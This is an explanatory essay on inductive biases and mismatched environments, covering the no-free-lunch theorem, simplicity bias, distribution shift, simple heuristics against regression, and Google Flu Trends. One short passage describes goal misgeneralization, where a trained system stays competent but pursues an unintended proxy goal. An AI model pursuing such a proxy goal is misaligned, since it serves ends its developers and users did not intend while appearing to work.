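# When an AI model's inductive biases do not fit the world it is deployed in

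## What are inductive biases, and what can they fail to match?

An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some generalisations over others that fit the same data equally well. Everything that learns from examples has one, whether it is a person guessing who will win a tennis match, a statistician drawing a line through scattered points, or a neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training). Learners need a bias because a limited set of examples can't determine the right answer for every new case. How well the bias works depends on the world in which the learner is used. Psychologists have studied this dependence in human judgment for decades. It matters in artificial intelligence because developers train a model under one set of conditions and release it into others, where the assumptions that worked in training may be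 wrong.

### Two rules that fit the same data

The usual definition of inductive bias comes from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who in 1980 described bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples (quoted in Gordon and desJardins). In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) use a small example to show why a learner needs such a basis.

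An unknown rule takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a number from the same range. A learner sees that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11, and must predict what 0 gives. The identity rule, which returns every number unchanged, predicts 0. Another rule computes x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) and returns the remainder after division by 19. The added product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so this rule also fits the observations, but it predicts 9 for 0. In total, about 288 quintillion rules fit the three observations, and they divide evenly among the 19 possible answers for 0, with about 15 quintillion rules for each.

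Nearly everyone picks the identity rule, but it is hard to explain why without assuming the answer. Statistical learning theory, the standard mathematical account of learning from samples, gives a reason to choose from a small family of rules, because a large family can fit almost anything. However, it does not determine which small family to choose. The identity belongs to the family of straight-line rules, which has only 361 members, but the cubic rule belongs to a family of the same size, the rules of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b.

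A bias can be a restriction, which rules out some generalisations altogether, or a preference, which allows them all but ranks them. In Bayesian inference, the prior makes this ranking explicit by giving each hypothesis a probability before the data come in. A learner that gave every rule the same prior probability would favour none of them, but it could infer nothing about cases it had not observed. In the example above, it would discard every rule that contradicts the three observations and still assign a probability of 1/19 to each possible answer for 0.

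### The no-free-lunch theorem

In the 1990s, David Wolpert proved that all learning algorithms have the same average error on cases they have not seen, if every possible world is weighted equally. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates this with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl. Each kind is either tasty or not, which makes 256 possible worlds. Suppose someone has tasted six of the eight kinds. Four possible worlds remain, one for each way of labelling the last two. Whatever an algorithm predicts for those two kinds, it gets both right in one of the four worlds, one right in two of them, and neither right in the last. Every algorithm therefore has an average error of one half on the untasted kinds.

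The no-free-lunch theorem shows that if all possible learning problems are weighted equally, every algorithm has the same average error on cases it has not seen. For yes-or-no questions, that error is 50%. Cross-validation, the common practice of choosing the method that does best on data set aside for testing, therefore does no better on this average than choosing the method that does worst.

The theorem's conclusion depends on the equal weighting. If every labelling of the unseen cases is equally likely, then the cases already seen carry no information about them, and learning is impossible by assumption. Critics made this objection soon after the theorem appeared. Wolpert answered that anyone who prefers another weighting must justify it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply, fairly, that the uniform weighting needs a justification too and that Wolpert has not supplied one. They keep a weaker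 claim that doesn't need the uniform weighting. For any algorithm that goes from data alone to conclusions, there is a situation in which it does badly while some other algorithm does well. This claim is enough for the argument about mismatch. It is compatible with some algorithms being better than others in the world as it is, and rules out only that one of them is best everywhere.

Wolpert's retrospective, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), explains that the performance of any learning algorithm depends on an inner product of two vectors, both indexed by all the possible target functions. Roughly, one vector describes what the algorithm guesses and the other describes how probable each target function is. An inner product measures how far two vectors point the same way, so an algorithm performs well when its guesses align with the world it is used in, and neither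 vector alone determines performance.

### Real data are compressible

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, accept the theorem but argue that it has little bearing on practice. They measure how patterned a string of data is by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program can be shorter than the string it produces if the string has a pattern, but almost all strings have none and need a program about as long as themselves. For a string of bits drawn at random, the chance that some program at least 20 bits shorter can produce it is below one in half a million. The uniform average in Wolpert's theorem is therefore taken almost entirely over patternless data.

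The data people collect look nothing like this. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of real image and table datasets, and got most of them far below the size that random labels would need. They also tested a deliberate mismatch by taking tables on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, turning each row into a small picture with one pixel per column, and training a convolutional network on the pictures. Convolutional networks are designed for photographs, where neighbouring pixels are related, but in these pictures the arrangement of pixels meant nothing. The network still predicted well. An upper bound on its error, calculated from its training error, its compressed size and the number of examples, came close to the error the researchers measured on new rows. The network's general preference for simple functions seems to have carried over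 to the tables, even though its specialised assumption about pictures was useless there.

So a preference for simple functions is often a good bet, though how good, and why, is still in dispute. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out that the length of a description depends on the language. The identity rule may be short in one language and the cubic rule in another, and the data don't determine which language to use. The three know of no theorem linking an individual rule's simplicity to success on new cases, comparable to the theorems for small families of rules. In their view, the preference is a substantive assumption about the data, and calling it Occam's razor makes it look more innocent than it is. They also consider the possibility that data are simple partly because people select, sort and label them. If so, a system that moves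 from a curated dataset to uncurated data may lose some of the regularity it relied on.

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that the simplicity bias of standard networks is close to ideal for classifying images but poorly suited to many problems with tabular data or numerical outputs. This need not contradict the experiment with clicks and airline delays, because a bias can help a model do much better than guessing even when a different bias would work better still.

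### Built-in and learned biases

Some of a neural network's assumptions exist before it is trained on any data. These built-in biases come from its architecture and training method. For example, a convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so it treats a pattern the same way wherever it occurs. A trained model also has learned biases, which it acquires from its data and carries into new tasks.

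Goldblum and colleagues separated the bias built into GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, from what it learned from text. They set the model's parameters at random, before any training, and had it produce sequences of ten symbols, using only two different symbols. Repetitive sequences, such as one symbol ten times over, came out exponentially more often than irregular ones, a preference that could not have come from text. The trained version of GPT-2 showed the same preference more strongly, presumably because ordinary text is highly structured. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) attributes much of the recent progress of large models to biases that go well beyond simplicity.

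Selection and training can sharpen a learner's biases, but the learner needs some bias to begin with. Ebtekar and colleagues show this with a toy version of evolution. Each creature in a huge population carries one fixed rule that maps each number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range, and it survives a day only if its rule returns that day's number unchanged. The numbers on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11, and the number on the fourth day is new. If the population began with every possible rule in equal shares, only one in 19 of the creatures that survived the first three days survives the fourth, which is exactly the rate expected by chance. If the population began with more of the rules that simple circuits can compute, a larger share survives the fourth day.

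Past success does not remove the circularity either. If a bias worked on the last thousand problems, that is evidence it will work on the next one only if the next one resembles them, which is a further assumption.

### Environments and how they shift

An environment consists of the situations a learner meets, how often they occur, and the statistical relations that hold in them. Statisticians describe it by a joint distribution, P(X, Y), which gives the probability of inputs X occurring together with outcome Y. The training distribution generated the training examples, and the deployment distribution generates the cases the finished system has to handle. The classical guarantees of learning theory assume that the two are identical. Any difference between them is called a distribution shift.

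The joint distribution of inputs X and outcomes Y can be written as P(Y|X)P(X) or P(X|Y)P(Y), where P(Y|X) is the probability of the outcome given the inputs. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that models what students know, classifies shifts in this distribution by which factor changes.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but each input still goes with the same outcome. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night. Fog heavier than the designers expected also causes covariate shift, as does a camera that starts to blur.

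Label shift is a change in how often each outcome occurs, P(Y), while the inputs typical of each outcome stay the same. Suppose a disease becomes ten times as common but its symptoms do not change. A model that learned to treat a cough as almost certainly harmless will now miss more patients. Hodge and colleagues also count the appearance of a new class of outcome as label shift.

Concept shift changes P(Y|X), the relation between a cue and an outcome. A cue is an observable feature that a learner uses to predict something it cannot observe. After the shift, the same cue predicts a different outcome, or predicts the old one less reliably. This is perhaps the hardest shift to adapt to, because P(Y|X) is what a predictive model tries to estimate. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), shifts in the inputs dominate in computer vision, because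 people label a picture of a dog as a dog wherever the picture comes from, but concept shift is common in tabular data, because the tables leave out variables that affect the outcome.

These shifts can break different assumptions. In the earlier example with the numbers from 0 to 18, a learner might settle on the cubic rule when the identity rule is true. The error stays hidden as long as only 4, 8 and 11 turn up. The first 0 exposes it, because the learner's answer for 0 came from its bias rather than its data, even though the true rule has not changed. Under concept shift, the true rule itself changes, so even a learner that had found it goes wrong.

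### Two blades and two cues

Herbert Simon, an economist and AI researcher, compared the mind and its task environment to the blades of a pair of scissors, because studying one blade will not explain how the scissors cut. Todd and Gigerenzer, two of the main proponents of ecological rationality, build on this image in *Environments That Make Us Smart* (2007). Ecological rationality is the view that a strategy is good or bad only relative to the structure of the environment in which someone uses it. They oppose the older ideal that good decisions follow one general method, such as Bayes's rule, in every setting.

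One of their examples is a heuristic, a simple inference strategy that deliberately ignores some of the available information. It predicts that a tennis player whose name you recognise will beat one whose name you don't. For the men's matches at Wimbledon in 2003, the pooled name recognition of tennis novices correctly predicted 72% of the winners, against 69% for the experts' ratings. That is a small margin from one tournament. It is more important that the heuristic works only if people talk more about winners than about losers. The same heuristic would fail for judging the size of Chernobyl, which people know for reasons unrelated to its population, and few people rely on it there.

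Bhui, Dorst and colleagues, in *The roots of rationality*, trace ecological rationality back to the no-free-lunch theorems, according to which every assumption an algorithm makes is misleading in some environment. The damage depends on how often the learner meets such an environment.

Suppose a learner can rely on either of two cues, each of which always points to one of two answers. A cue's validity is the share of its inferences that are correct. In the training world, it is 95% for cue A and 80% for cue B. A learner biased towards the single most valid cue uses A, which is the right choice given its evidence. After deployment, a fraction q of cases comes from a changed world, where A is right only 40% of the time and B is still right 80% of the time. A's overall accuracy is then 0.95(1 − q) + 0.40q, or 0.95 − 0.55q. It falls below B's 80% once q exceeds 0.15/0.55, or about 27%.

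| Share of cases from the changed world | Accuracy with cue A | Accuracy with cue B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 80% |
| 10% | 89.5% | 80% |
| 27% | about 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 100% | 40% | 80% |

More data from the training world would not have helped the learner foresee the problem, since every new example there confirms that A is the better cue. Keeping A can still be right when change is possible, and A remains clearly better if one case in ten comes from the changed world. The threshold assumes that all errors are equally bad. If an error in the changed world is three times as bad as one in the familiar world, B becomes the better choice when about 11% of cases come from the changed world.

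A learner that relies on cue A for too long simply gives wrong answers. A system that pursues a goal can fail in another way, because its training may fit several goals, just as three observations fit several rules. In goal misgeneralization, a system stays competent in new situations but pursues an unintended goal, even though its training reward was correct. The unintended goal is typically a proxy goal, which leads to nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but to different behaviour in some other situations.

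## When do simple strategies predict better than complex ones?

A learner with two cues can pick the more valid one, but most problems offer many more cues. The usual statistical advice is to use them all, weighting each by what it adds to the others. In the late 1990s, Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues tested this advice against two heuristics that ignore much of the information, and the heuristics often predicted new cases better. It is now fairly clear when this happens, but a later analysis suggests that ignoring information is not the reason.

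### Take-the-best and tallying

Both heuristics infer which of two objects has the higher value on something unobserved, such as which of two German cities has more inhabitants. The cues are yes-or-no features, for example whether a city is a state capital or has a football team in the top league. Take-the-best has three steps:

1. Go through the cues in order of validity, starting with the most valid.
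2. Stop at the first cue on which the two objects differ.
3. Choose the object that this cue favours.

A cue's validity is the share of past comparisons in which it pointed to the correct object, counting only those in which the cue differed between the two objects. Suppose that in 40 comparisons exactly one of the two cities had a football team, and that this city was the larger one 36 times. The cue's validity is then 36/40, or 90%. The calculation treats each cue separately, so two cues with high validity both stay near the top of the order even if they nearly always occur together and the second adds almost nothing to the first.

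Tallying uses every cue and gives them all the same weight. A person who tallies counts the cues in favour of each object and picks the object with more, so they only need to know which object each cue favours. With either heuristic, they guess if there is a tie. The two heuristics disagree when, for example, the most valid cue favours one city and two weaker cues favour the other. Take-the-best then picks the first city, and tallying picks the second.

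Their main competitor was multiple regression, which gives each cue its own weight, chosen so that the weighted sum of the cues comes as close as possible to the known outcomes in the training examples. The weights account for overlap between cues.

### The contest on 20 data sets

In the 1970s, Robin Dawes and other psychologists found that tallying, which gives every cue equal weight, predicts nearly as well as regression, and sometimes better. The early comparisons were uneven because they tested regression, but not tallying, on new cases. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) describes a 1999 study by Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein that corrected this by having each strategy learn from one part of a data set and predict the other. The study used 20 data sets, half of them from a regression textbook, on subjects such as house prices, the hours that mammals sleep and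 the dropout rates of Chicago high schools.

| Strategy | Cues looked up, on average | Correct on the training cases | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| One cue at a time, in random order | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression fitted the training cases best but lost nine percentage points on new ones, while take-the-best lost four. Such a loss is a sign of overfitting, in which a method treats accidents of its training sample as regularities. The order of the cues matters too, as the last row shows: relying on a single cue without a good order was six points less accurate on new cases than take-the-best. Psychologists call these results less-is-more effects, because beyond some point, using more information makes predictions worse. Gigerenzer's group had expected take-the-best to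 do slightly worse than regression. When they asked experienced decision theorists to guess the result, most estimated that it would do five to ten points worse, and nobody guessed that it would win.

A lead of three points is modest, though, and the way the original study prepared its data probably helped the heuristics. *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2018), which reanalysed the same data, reports that the study split each numerical cue at its median. A house therefore counted only as large or small, although regression could have used its exact size.

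### A dispute over the test

Multiple regression can only add cues up, so a more flexible method might have beaten the heuristics. *Fast, frugal, and rational* (Chater, Oaksford and colleagues, 2003) tested four such methods on the German cities: a small neural network, the decision-tree program C4.5, and two methods that judged each new pair of cities by its similarity to stored pairs. The 83 cities, with nine cues each, gave 6,806 comparisons, counting every pair in both orders. Take-the-best did better than the others when the methods learned from a small share of these comparisons, and almost as well when they learned from a large share. Chater and colleagues concluded that the methods performed similarly on this task, and that it gives no strong reason to prefer take-the-best as an account of how people think.

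However, they scored every method on all 6,806 comparisons, including those used to train it. Memorising the training examples therefore raised a method's score, and raised it more as the training sample grew. When 80% of the comparisons were used for training, only a fifth of the score reflected new cases. In 2006, Henry Brighton repeated the test but scored the methods only on unseen cases. Take-the-best then outperformed every other method at every training sample size, and a similar analysis of the 20 data sets usually gave the same result.

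Brighton's test is the right one for measuring how well a method predicts, but it doesn't address another argument in the 2003 paper. Chater and colleagues also argued that when a heuristic works, someone still has to explain why, and that the explanation will use the same probability theory that the heuristic seems to do without. We also can't infer much about modern neural networks from the contest. The network in this study had two hidden units and at most a few thousand examples, and large networks are themselves biased toward simple functions.

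### Bias, variance and noise

The usual explanation for less-is-more effects starts from a formula for prediction error. Suppose an outcome equals a true function h(x) plus random noise with variance σ². A learner that has seen a training sample D predicts f_D(x), and f̄(x) is the average of its predictions over all possible samples of the same size. Its expected squared error on a new observation at x is

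(f̄(x) − h(x))² + E[(f_D(x) − f̄(x))²] + σ²

where E stands for the average over samples. The first term is the squared bias, the part of the error that remains after averaging over samples. The second is the variance, which measures how much the learner's predictions change from one sample to the next. The third is the noise, which no learner can remove. There are no cross terms, because the deviations from f̄ average out to zero and the noise in a new observation has nothing to do with the training sample.

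Bias in this formula means systematic error, which is a narrower concept than inductive bias. A learner that considers only cubic curves has a strong inductive bias, but it has zero statistical bias if the true curve is a cubic.

Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate the formula with daily temperatures in London in 2000. They drew random samples of 30 days and fitted polynomials of different degrees to them. Polynomials of higher degree fitted the sampled days more closely, but the error on other days fell only up to degree 4 and then rose. A polynomial of degree 12 can bend towards individual warm and cold days, which will fall on different dates in the next sample.

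Nobody knows the true curve for real temperatures, so they repeated the exercise for a fictional place where they had set it to be a cubic. Polynomials of degree 1 and 2 are biased because they can't match a cubic's shape. Polynomials of degree 3 or higher have no bias, but their variance grows with the degree. Degree 3 predicted best, as expected. More surprisingly, degree 2 predicted better than degree 10, even though only degree 10 includes the true curve.

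A standard result for least-squares fitting is that a polynomial of degree d fitted to n observations has an average variance of σ²(d + 1)/n over the observed days, where σ² is the noise variance and d + 1 is the number of coefficients to estimate. With 30 observations, the variance is 0.10σ² for degree 2 and about 0.37σ² for degree 10, so the simpler curve predicts better as long as its squared bias is less than about 0.27σ². With 300 observations, the limit drops to about 0.027σ², and the quadratic has to be very close to the true curve to predict better. Because the limit rises with more noise and falls with more data, simple strategies do best when observations are few and noisy.

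The same reasoning applies to take-the-best. Almost any flexible method can reproduce its decisions, so if it predicts better, the reason must be lower variance, not lower bias. Gigerenzer and Brighton checked this with a version of the heuristic that recalculates the validity of the remaining cues using only the pairs that earlier cues left undecided. This version accounts for overlap between cues and fits training data better, but on the German cities it predicted only about as well as the neural network and the decision trees. Each recalculation uses fewer pairs than the last, so the order of the cues depends increasingly on chance.

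The plain and careful versions of take-the-best were also compared in two artificial environments. The plain version predicted better in the one where every cue was as strongly related to the outcome as it could be. The careful version predicted better in the other, where the cues were unrelated to each other and fell off steeply in importance. Neither version had noticeable bias in either environment, so plain take-the-best can lose even when it is free of bias, because its variance is sometimes higher.

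Dividing money equally among investments is an even simpler rule. It doesn't use past prices, so its variance is zero, and that can be enough to match complex models. Harry Markowitz won a Nobel prize for a method of finding the best mix of investments, but he divided his own retirement savings equally among the funds on offer. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal compared equal division with 14 optimising models on seven investment problems, giving the models ten years of stock data to learn from. Equal division came first on one measure of returns and fifth on another, and none of the models consistently earned more.

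### Environments that suit simple rules

Low variance helps little if the bias is large, and the size of the bias depends on the environment. *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics* (Şimşek, 2013) examines three environmental structures in which a simple rule makes the same choice as a linear rule, which adds up weighted cues as regression does.

The first structure is dominance. One object dominates another if every cue on which they differ favours the first. The cue weights then don't affect the choice, so take-the-best, tallying and the linear rule all pick the same object, provided they use the correct direction for each cue.

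Cumulative dominance also requires knowing the order of the weights, but still not their sizes. Şimşek's example is two piles of coins. The first has six one-dollar coins, four fifty-cent coins and two ten-cent coins, and the second has three, five and one. The first pile does not dominate the second, because the second has more fifty-cent coins. But the running counts of coins, starting from the most valuable, are 6, 10 and 12 for the first pile and 3, 8 and 9 for the second. The first pile is ahead at every step, so someone who knew only the order of the coins' values could tell that it is worth more.

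The third structure concerns the weights themselves. They are noncompensatory if each weight is larger than the sum of all the weights after it. With yes-or-no cues, the first cue that separates two objects then always settles the matter. The weights 8, 4, 2 and 1 have this property, because 8 is more than 4 + 2 + 1, 4 is more than 2 + 1, and 2 is more than 1. Whatever the later cues say, they can't make up for the first. The weights 4, 3, 3 and 2 don't have it. Suppose object A has only the first feature and object B has only the second and third:

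| Weights | Score of A | Score of B | Linear rule | Take-the-best | Tallying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 4, 2, 1 | 8 | 6 | A | A | B |
| 4, 3, 3, 2 | 4 | 6 | B | A | B |

Take-the-best and tallying suit different environments. If the linear rule is correct, take-the-best is safe with the first set of weights but makes a mistake with the second, while tallying does the reverse.

Even with unsuitable weights, such mistakes can be rare. Four yes-or-no cues allow 16 different objects, which form 120 pairs. With the weights 4, 3, 3 and 2, take-the-best contradicts the linear rule in only nine of these pairs, and the linear rule ties in another five. The linear rule can override the first cue that differs between two objects only if at least two later cues favor the other object, which doesn't happen in most pairs.

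Şimşek found the same pattern in 51 real data sets from fields including medicine, sport and transport. The data sets included the 20 from the earlier contest, and each contained between 12 and 601 objects. For each data set, she trained a linear rule using regression that limits the size of the weights. She then counted how often the helpful structures occurred, both with the original cues and with cues split at the median. The figures are averages over the 51 data sets.

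| Share of pairs in which | Original cues | Yes-or-no cues |
|---|---|---|
| one object dominates, or the two are equivalent | 25% | 51% |
| one object cumulatively dominates, or the two are equivalent | 58% | 87% |
| the first separating cue gives the linear rule's choice | 83% | 93% |

On average, only 17% of the linear rules for a data set had truly noncompensatory weights, and in 32 of the 51 data sets almost none did. But the first separating cue nearly always gave the same answer as the full linear rule. In the median data set, deciding by that cue alone was 96% as accurate as the full rule with the original cues, and practically as accurate with yes-or-no cues. On one data set with the original cues, however, it was only about half as accurate as the linear rule.

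These figures show what a simple rule could achieve, since Şimşek took the order and direction of the cues from the trained linear rule. A person using take-the-best would have to find them some other way. The linear rule's average accuracy fell from 79% to 74% when the cues were split at the median, which removes their numerical detail, so the 1999 contest does seem to have put regression at a disadvantage.

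A cue's importance can also be measured by its odds, v/(1 − v), where v is its validity. Gigerenzer and Brighton cite a theorem by Katsikopoulos and Martignon about cues that are independent of each other given the outcome. For such cues, take-the-best is the best possible strategy if each cue's odds exceed the product of the odds of all the cues after it. Validities of 90%, 70% and 60% meet this condition, because the odds are 9, 2.33 and 1.5, and 9 is more than 2.33 × 1.5. Validities of 80%, 75% and 70% don't, because the odds are 4, 3 and 2.33, and 4 is less than 3 × 2.33, so the two weaker cues should overrule the strongest one when they both disagree with it.

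### Heuristics as infinitely strong priors

Parpart, Jones and Love gave a different account of why these heuristics work. They proved that tallying and take-the-best are both limiting cases of Bayesian inference as the prior gets stronger.

Their starting point is ridge regression, a common remedy for overfitting. It selects the weights w that minimise

‖y − Xw‖² + θ‖w‖²

Here X contains the cues for each training pair, and y contains the outcomes. The first term is the squared error on the training pairs. The second term penalizes large weights, and θ sets the strength of the penalty. This penalty is equivalent to a prior under which each weight comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance η². A smaller η makes both the prior and the penalty stronger.

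The half-ridge model adds the assumption that the direction of each cue is known in advance, so the prior for each weight covers only one side of zero. As η approaches zero, so do all the weights, but a choice between two objects depends only on the ratios between the weights, so dividing them all by η changes nothing. The prior for each rescaled weight, u = w/η, is half of a standard normal curve whatever η is. The probability of the training data depends on u only through the product ηu, which approaches zero as η does. In the limit, the data are equally probable whatever u is, so they no longer affect it. Every rescaled weight then has the same average size, √(2/π) or about 0.8, and the sign of its cue, so the model adds up the cues with equal weights, as tallying does.

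At the other extreme, when η is very large, the prior fixes only the signs of the weights, and the model is close to ordinary regression. Tallying and regression are therefore the two ends of one scale, and models between them let the data change the weights to some extent.

Parpart and colleagues built a second model for take-the-best, based on the overlap between cues. They copied the outcome as many times as there are cues and used every cue to predict every copy. The prior penalises only the cross-weights, which connect a cue to the copies belonging to other cues. Without a penalty, each copy receives the ordinary regression weights. With an infinite penalty, each cue predicts only its own copy, with a weight of 2v − 1, where v is the cue's validity. A cue that is right 90% of the time therefore gets a weight of 0.8, and one that is right half the time gets zero. Choosing according to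 the copy with the strongest prediction then means following the most valid cue that separates the objects, which is take-the-best. Counting the signs of the predictions instead gives tallying again, this time with directions learned from the data.

Parpart and colleagues then tried priors of different strengths on the 20 data sets from the original contest. They trained the half-ridge model on 10, 20 or 115 pairs and repeated each test with 1,000 random splits. (Two of the data sets were too small for 115 pairs.) On all 20 data sets and at every training size, the half-ridge model predicted best with a prior of intermediate strength. The second model also did best with intermediate priors on all 20.

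In the half-ridge test, even the regression end of the scale did better than tallying. This is the opposite of the 1999 result, because the model already had the correct cue directions. When both methods had to learn the directions from the training pairs, less-is-more effects came back. So regression predicts poorly in small samples partly because it gives some cues the wrong sign.

### Does ignoring information help?

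Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that in the right environment people would gain nothing from a complex strategy, even with unlimited information and computation. Parpart and colleagues reply that this depends on which complex strategy they use. A Bayesian learner with the correct prior won't do worse on average by using more data, because it weights each piece of evidence appropriately. If regression loses to take-the-best, it is because regression relies too heavily on a small sample. Giving the sample less weight would solve the problem while still allowing regression to learn from it.

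Their evidence for this has weaknesses. The half-ridge model took its cue directions from the full data sets, including the test pairs. This may be less of an advantage than it looks, because Katsikopoulos, Schooler and Hertwig (2010) found that people's intuitions about cue directions are often enough for take-the-best to do well, and the second model learned its directions from the training pairs alone. A bigger problem is that the best strength for the prior could be identified only from the test results. A learner with ten training pairs has to choose a strength in advance, and a bad choice could hurt its predictions more than the best one helps. The researchers also split the data by pairs, so the same house could appear in both training and testing, which probably makes prediction easier for flexible methods than entirely new houses would.

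Even so, Parpart and colleagues better explain why heuristics predict well. Gigerenzer and Brighton themselves attribute the gain to lower variance, and discarding information is only one way to lower it. They even mention ridge regression, which accepts some bias in return for a larger reduction in variance. Part of their claim is still useful, because heuristics often beat ordinary regression on small samples and don't require choosing a prior strength, which could be set wrong.

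The two accounts also differ about what happens as data accumulate. Tallying with known cue directions makes the same choices after a million examples as after none. Take-the-best can improve its order of cues with more data, but it never combines them. Parpart and colleagues reanalyzed one data set of 22 houses with ten cues. Take-the-best predicted prices better than regression after 20 training pairs, but regression was ahead after 100.

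### A heuristic that data can override

If a heuristic is a good assumption that is held too rigidly, one can keep the assumption and loosen it. Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love (2020), in *Robust priors for regularized regression*, did this by changing the point towards which ridge regression pulls the weights. The usual version pulls them towards zero, as if the most likely state of affairs were that no cue predicts anything. That is a strange thing to expect of, say, the skill of the builders and the quality of a house. Their version minimises

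‖y − Xw‖² + θ‖w − w_prior‖²

where w_prior is the solution that a heuristic gives. They first fit the heuristic to the training data. For tallying, this yields weights of equal size with the right signs, and for take-the-best it yields weights that double from each cue to the next more valid one, much like 8, 4, 2 and 1. Then they fit the regression, with a penalty for moving away from these weights. If θ is zero, the result is ordinary regression, and as θ grows, it approaches the heuristic.

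With a single cue, the estimated weight moves from the heuristic's weight toward the regression weight as observations accumulate. If the cue is always 1 or −1, the estimate after n observations is (n × w_data + θ × w_prior)/(n + θ), where w_data is the weight from ordinary regression and w_prior is the heuristic's weight. Suppose w_prior is 0.5, w_data is 0.1, and θ is 50. The estimate is about 0.43 after ten observations, still close to the heuristic's weight, and about 0.14 after 500.

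Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues tested the method on the same 20 data sets, with 50 training pairs each. Its accuracy held up at every strength of the prior, because even with the strongest prior it reduced to a reasonable heuristic. Ordinary ridge regression did well with moderate penalties and got worse with high ones. A nonzero starting point was not enough by itself, since accuracy no longer held up when they shuffled ordinary regression weights among the cues and used those as the prior.

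The pattern was similar in distinguishing malignant from benign breast tumours, with 478 cases and nine cues. In simulated brain scans, where the aim was to recover known weights, the prior was another simple method that largely ignores overlap. With a moderate penalty, the combination was more accurate than either the simple method or full regression.

Someone still has to choose which heuristic to start from, though on these data sets it made little difference whether the prior came from tallying or take-the-best. More data can also correct a poor starting point, provided they come from the environment where the learner will make predictions.

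## What happens to a good strategy when its environment changes?

Most comparisons of take-the-best, tallying and regression drew their training and test cases at random from the same data set, so they show which method learns best from a small sample of a world that stays the same. Forecasters also have to deal with changes that happen after they collect their data, and a method that learns well from a small sample can do badly when the world changes.

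### What cross-validation can't measure

Cross-validation, which scores a model on data held out from its training, estimates the model's error on new cases from the distribution that produced the data. If the model later receives cases from a different distribution, the score still estimates its error on the original one.

Cue A from the earlier example is right 95% of the time in the training world and 40% of the time in the changed one. Testing it on 1,000 held-out cases from the training world would give an accuracy of about 95%, with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. Using 100,000 cases would reduce the standard error to 0.07 points, but neither result depends on how often the changed world will occur or how well cue A works there.

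Holding out the most recent data is a stricter test than holding out a random sample. However, it covers only the changes that occurred in the held-out period, and sometimes nothing important changed.

### Google Flu Trends

Every week, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects figures from nearly 3,000 healthcare providers and publishes the share of visits that were for flu-like illness. The report comes out six days after the week it describes. In 2008, Google launched Google Flu Trends, which used people's searches to estimate the same share without the delay.

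Google's engineers started with 50 million search queries, selected 45 whose frequencies had closely followed the CDC's flu figures, and added up their frequencies in a linear model. They trained the model on data from 2003 to 2007 and tested it on data from 2007 to 2008, where its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) point out in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* that a high correlation does not guarantee accurate estimates, because correlation ignores constant errors. For example, predictions of 2, 3, 4 and 5 correlate perfectly with outcomes of 12, 13, 14 and 15, even though each prediction is too low by 10.

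The engineers were also matching 50 million queries to only 1,152 data points, so many queries were bound to fit for reasons unrelated to flu. Searches about high school basketball fitted well because basketball season, like flu season, is in winter, and the engineers removed them by hand. The test couldn't expose any other seasonal queries that remained, because 2007–2008 was another ordinary flu season that peaked in winter.

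Swine flu arrived in the spring of 2009 and spread through the summer. It was the first chance to evaluate Google Flu Trends on an outbreak outside the usual season, according to *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a study by researchers at Google and the CDC. The system's estimates were far too low. That September, Google introduced a new model that had learned from the start of the pandemic and used about 160 search variables. Between August 2011 and September 2013, this model overestimated the share of flu-related visits in 100 out of 108 weeks, in some cases by more than 50%. Google revised the model again in 2013 and 2014, then closed the service in 2015 without ever giving a reason (Kandula and Shaman, 2019, *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*).

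Much of this looks like concept shift, a change in the relation between a cue and the outcome. Google itself was changing that relation. In June 2011, it reported that its search engine now suggested additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it returned possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever or cough. Someone with a cold might then search for flu treatments, so these searches could become more common without more people having the flu.

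### A forecast from a single number

Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared Google Flu Trends with a simple rule, the recency heuristic, which has no parameters to estimate. It predicts that the share of flu-related visits in week t will equal o_(t−1), the share for week t−1 in the CDC's most recent weekly report.

The comparison covered every week for which Google had published an estimate, from March 2007 to August 2015. The researchers also tested a rule that used the figure from the same point in the previous year, and a regression that multiplies last week's figure by one number and adds another, re-estimating both numbers every week. The recency heuristic is the same regression with the multiplier fixed at one and the added number fixed at zero. The table gives the mean absolute error, the average size of the miss, in percentage points. The last column repeats the analysis with the figures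 the CDC first released, before late data came in. Those figures are missing for some summer weeks, so the two columns cover slightly different periods.

| Method | Final CDC figures | Initial CDC figures |
|---|---|---|
| Recency heuristic | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Regression on last week's figure | about 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Google Flu Trends | 0.38 | 0.42 |
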